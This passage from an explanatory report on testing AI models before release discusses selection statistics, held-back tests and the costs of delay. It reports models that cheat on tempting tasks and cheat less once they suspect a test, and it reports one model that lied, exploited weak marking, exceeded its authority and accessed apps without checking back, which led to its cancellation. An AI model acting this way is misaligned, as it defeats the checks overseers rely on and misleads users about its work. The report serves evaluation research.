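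With 500 trait questions and 27 variants, the study needs 13,500 answers, which is little work compared with training the variants. But one pool of 27 gives an imprecise result. A measured correlation of −0.3 would have a 95% confidence interval of about −0.61 to +0.09. A laboratory would need about four such pools to have a good chance of detecting a true correlation of −0.3. It should calculate the correlation within each pool and then average the results, because combining variants from different releases could distort the correlation.

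A laboratory that tested only the winner and one randomly chosen loser from each release would need about 40 releases to detect the same effect. That is ten times as many releases, though the total number of models tested would be similar.

Researchers outside the laboratories can start with public checkpoints, as Haupt and colleagues did with two collections. EvoLM has 110 checkpoints of models with up to 4 billion parameters, which differ in how much of each kind of training they received. PolyPythias repeats the same initial training with different random seeds, in models of up to 410 million parameters. Researchers could use these collections to see how pool correlations change when the variants differ by design or only by chance. But the models are much smaller than commercial ones, so the correlations might differ in a leading laboratory's pool.

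### Keeping some tests out of development

When someone chooses models by an honesty test, the winner's curse applies to that test too, so they should expect the chosen model to be less honest than its score suggests. Suppose a buyer gives the 56-question test from the earlier example to 13 tied models and takes the top scorer. That model will appear about 14 points more honest than average but will really be about 5 points more honest.

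The problem gets worse if developers also train on the test or change their methods until the results improve. Developers can guard against both problems by keeping a second trait test out of all training and selection decisions, then running it on the finished candidate just before release.

This method fails if the developer keeps trying candidates until one passes. If each dishonest candidate has a 10% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one of ten passes is about 65%. After a failure, the developer should look for the cause with other tests and use fresh questions for the next candidate. Writing those questions is most of the work.

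A test held back for the release decision should use different situations from the test that guided development, preferably ones taken from real use, and not just new questions of the same kind. A model trained to admit ignorance when asked about invented people might do so every time and still make unfounded claims about its own work.

Outside reviewers can check whether a developer's tests are good enough. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026), from the research organisation Transluce, describes a six-week arrangement in which Transluce members will work at OpenAI and examine its alignment tests, which measure whether models behave as intended. They plan to report publicly on how well the tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well without doing the intended task).

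### Models that suspect a test

Even a test that no developer has trained on can mislead if models behave differently when they think someone is testing them. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the forum user peralice measured how often two Claude models took a forbidden shortcut in a task designed to tempt them, then added one line saying the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour.

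| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The line doubled the gap between the models, from 23 points to 46. If both models had changed equally, the gap would have stayed the same and a buyer could still have compared them. Unequal changes make the comparison unreliable, and the model best at recognising tests gains the most.

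On a wider set of tasks that tempt models to cheat, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and the next-best model, Claude Opus 5.5, about 30%. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task that had an exploitable flaw, and peralice thought it lied and exploited weak marking about as much as Opus 5.5. A buyer who relied on the tempting tasks alone would probably have overestimated the difference between the two models. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

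A model that suspects it is being tested can also look worse than it is. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar real work. All six did worse in the tests, and the gaps were largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was for.

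In another experiment, telling models they were in a test made no significant difference, but telling them the test's true purpose or a false one changed their success rates substantially, in opposite directions. This fits the result for Claude Fable 5.2, because the added line mentioned behaviour as well as testing. Removing obvious signs of a test may therefore not be enough if a model can still guess, rightly or wrongly, what the task is meant to measure.

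Researchers can look for signs of suspicion in a model's written reasoning, but such checks may become less reliable. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute reports that, based on its pre-release tests of models, several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

According to a forum post by Ivanov, the outside testers Apollo Research said they could not properly assess Claude Opus 4.6's alignment and gave the model's awareness of testing as a reason. A developer that treated a lack of bad findings as a pass would have learned little from such a test.

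Evidence from real use avoids some of this problem. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring during training and deployment alongside fixed tests and adversarial audits, in which testers search for bad behaviour. Staff can use a candidate for real work under close monitoring before customers get it. But this exposes the company to the model's faults, and candidates given different work are harder to compare than candidates given the same test. Hsu and Arnesen say OpenAI has started to track the gap between tests and real use, which would show how far to trust each test.

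### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not meet a behavioural standard. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the company had expected the model to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at tasks done without human help.

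OpenAI shelved a new model after internal safety tests. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, explained in a statement that the model was less "lazy" than before but fell short on staying within its authority and telling users what it had done (Milwaukee Sun, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that internal tests found more deception in it than in its predecessor. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, adds that the model would go beyond its instructions without checking back.

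OpenAI treated these traits as minimum standards, so better performance elsewhere did not make up for failing to meet them. The decision suggests that the company kept its promise, made after the GPT-4o update, to let behavioural problems block a launch, at least when the tests found a clear problem.

The case also shows that a model can improve at its work while getting worse at reporting that work honestly. These changes may be linked, since a model that gives up less easily may also be more willing to exceed its permissions. But two differently trained models are too few to establish a link.

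Competition can weaken minimum standards. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of a clause in OpenAI's safety framework that lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Such changes are easier to notice when a developer publishes its minimums in advance and reports every exception.

### The cost of delay

The main objection to more testing is that it delays models that could help people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) says that AI already speeds up scientific discovery and helps researchers find treatments for diseases. A delay of a few weeks could therefore harm people, even if no one can identify them.

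More tests also mean more false alarms. If an acceptable model has a 5% chance of failing each of ten independent tests, it has a 40% chance of failing at least one. A developer can reduce false alarms by letting only a few kinds of serious fault block a release and by repeating borderline tests with new questions.

However, much of the testing needn't delay anything. A developer can test the traits of existing variants at the same time as their capabilities, and a tie-break only changes which variant it releases. If the chosen variant's accuracy is less than a point below the top scorer's, few users will notice the difference.

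When a test delays a release, users lose only the new model's advantage over the one they already have. A two-week test is worthwhile if the chance of finding a serious fault, multiplied by the harm avoided, is greater than two weeks of that advantage. The loss in the GPT-6.1 Astra case was probably modest by this measure, since customers could keep using GPT-6 Astra and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

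A developer that delays a release for testing can also lose customers if its rivals don't run the same tests. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises OpenAI's proposed solution, in which laboratories adopt common rules and show that their safeguards are adequate before they pass agreed levels of capability. OpenAI also says that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, which put it at some competitive disadvantage. Common rules would spread that burden across laboratories, but the proposal does not yet set the first threshold or define how a laboratory would pass the check.
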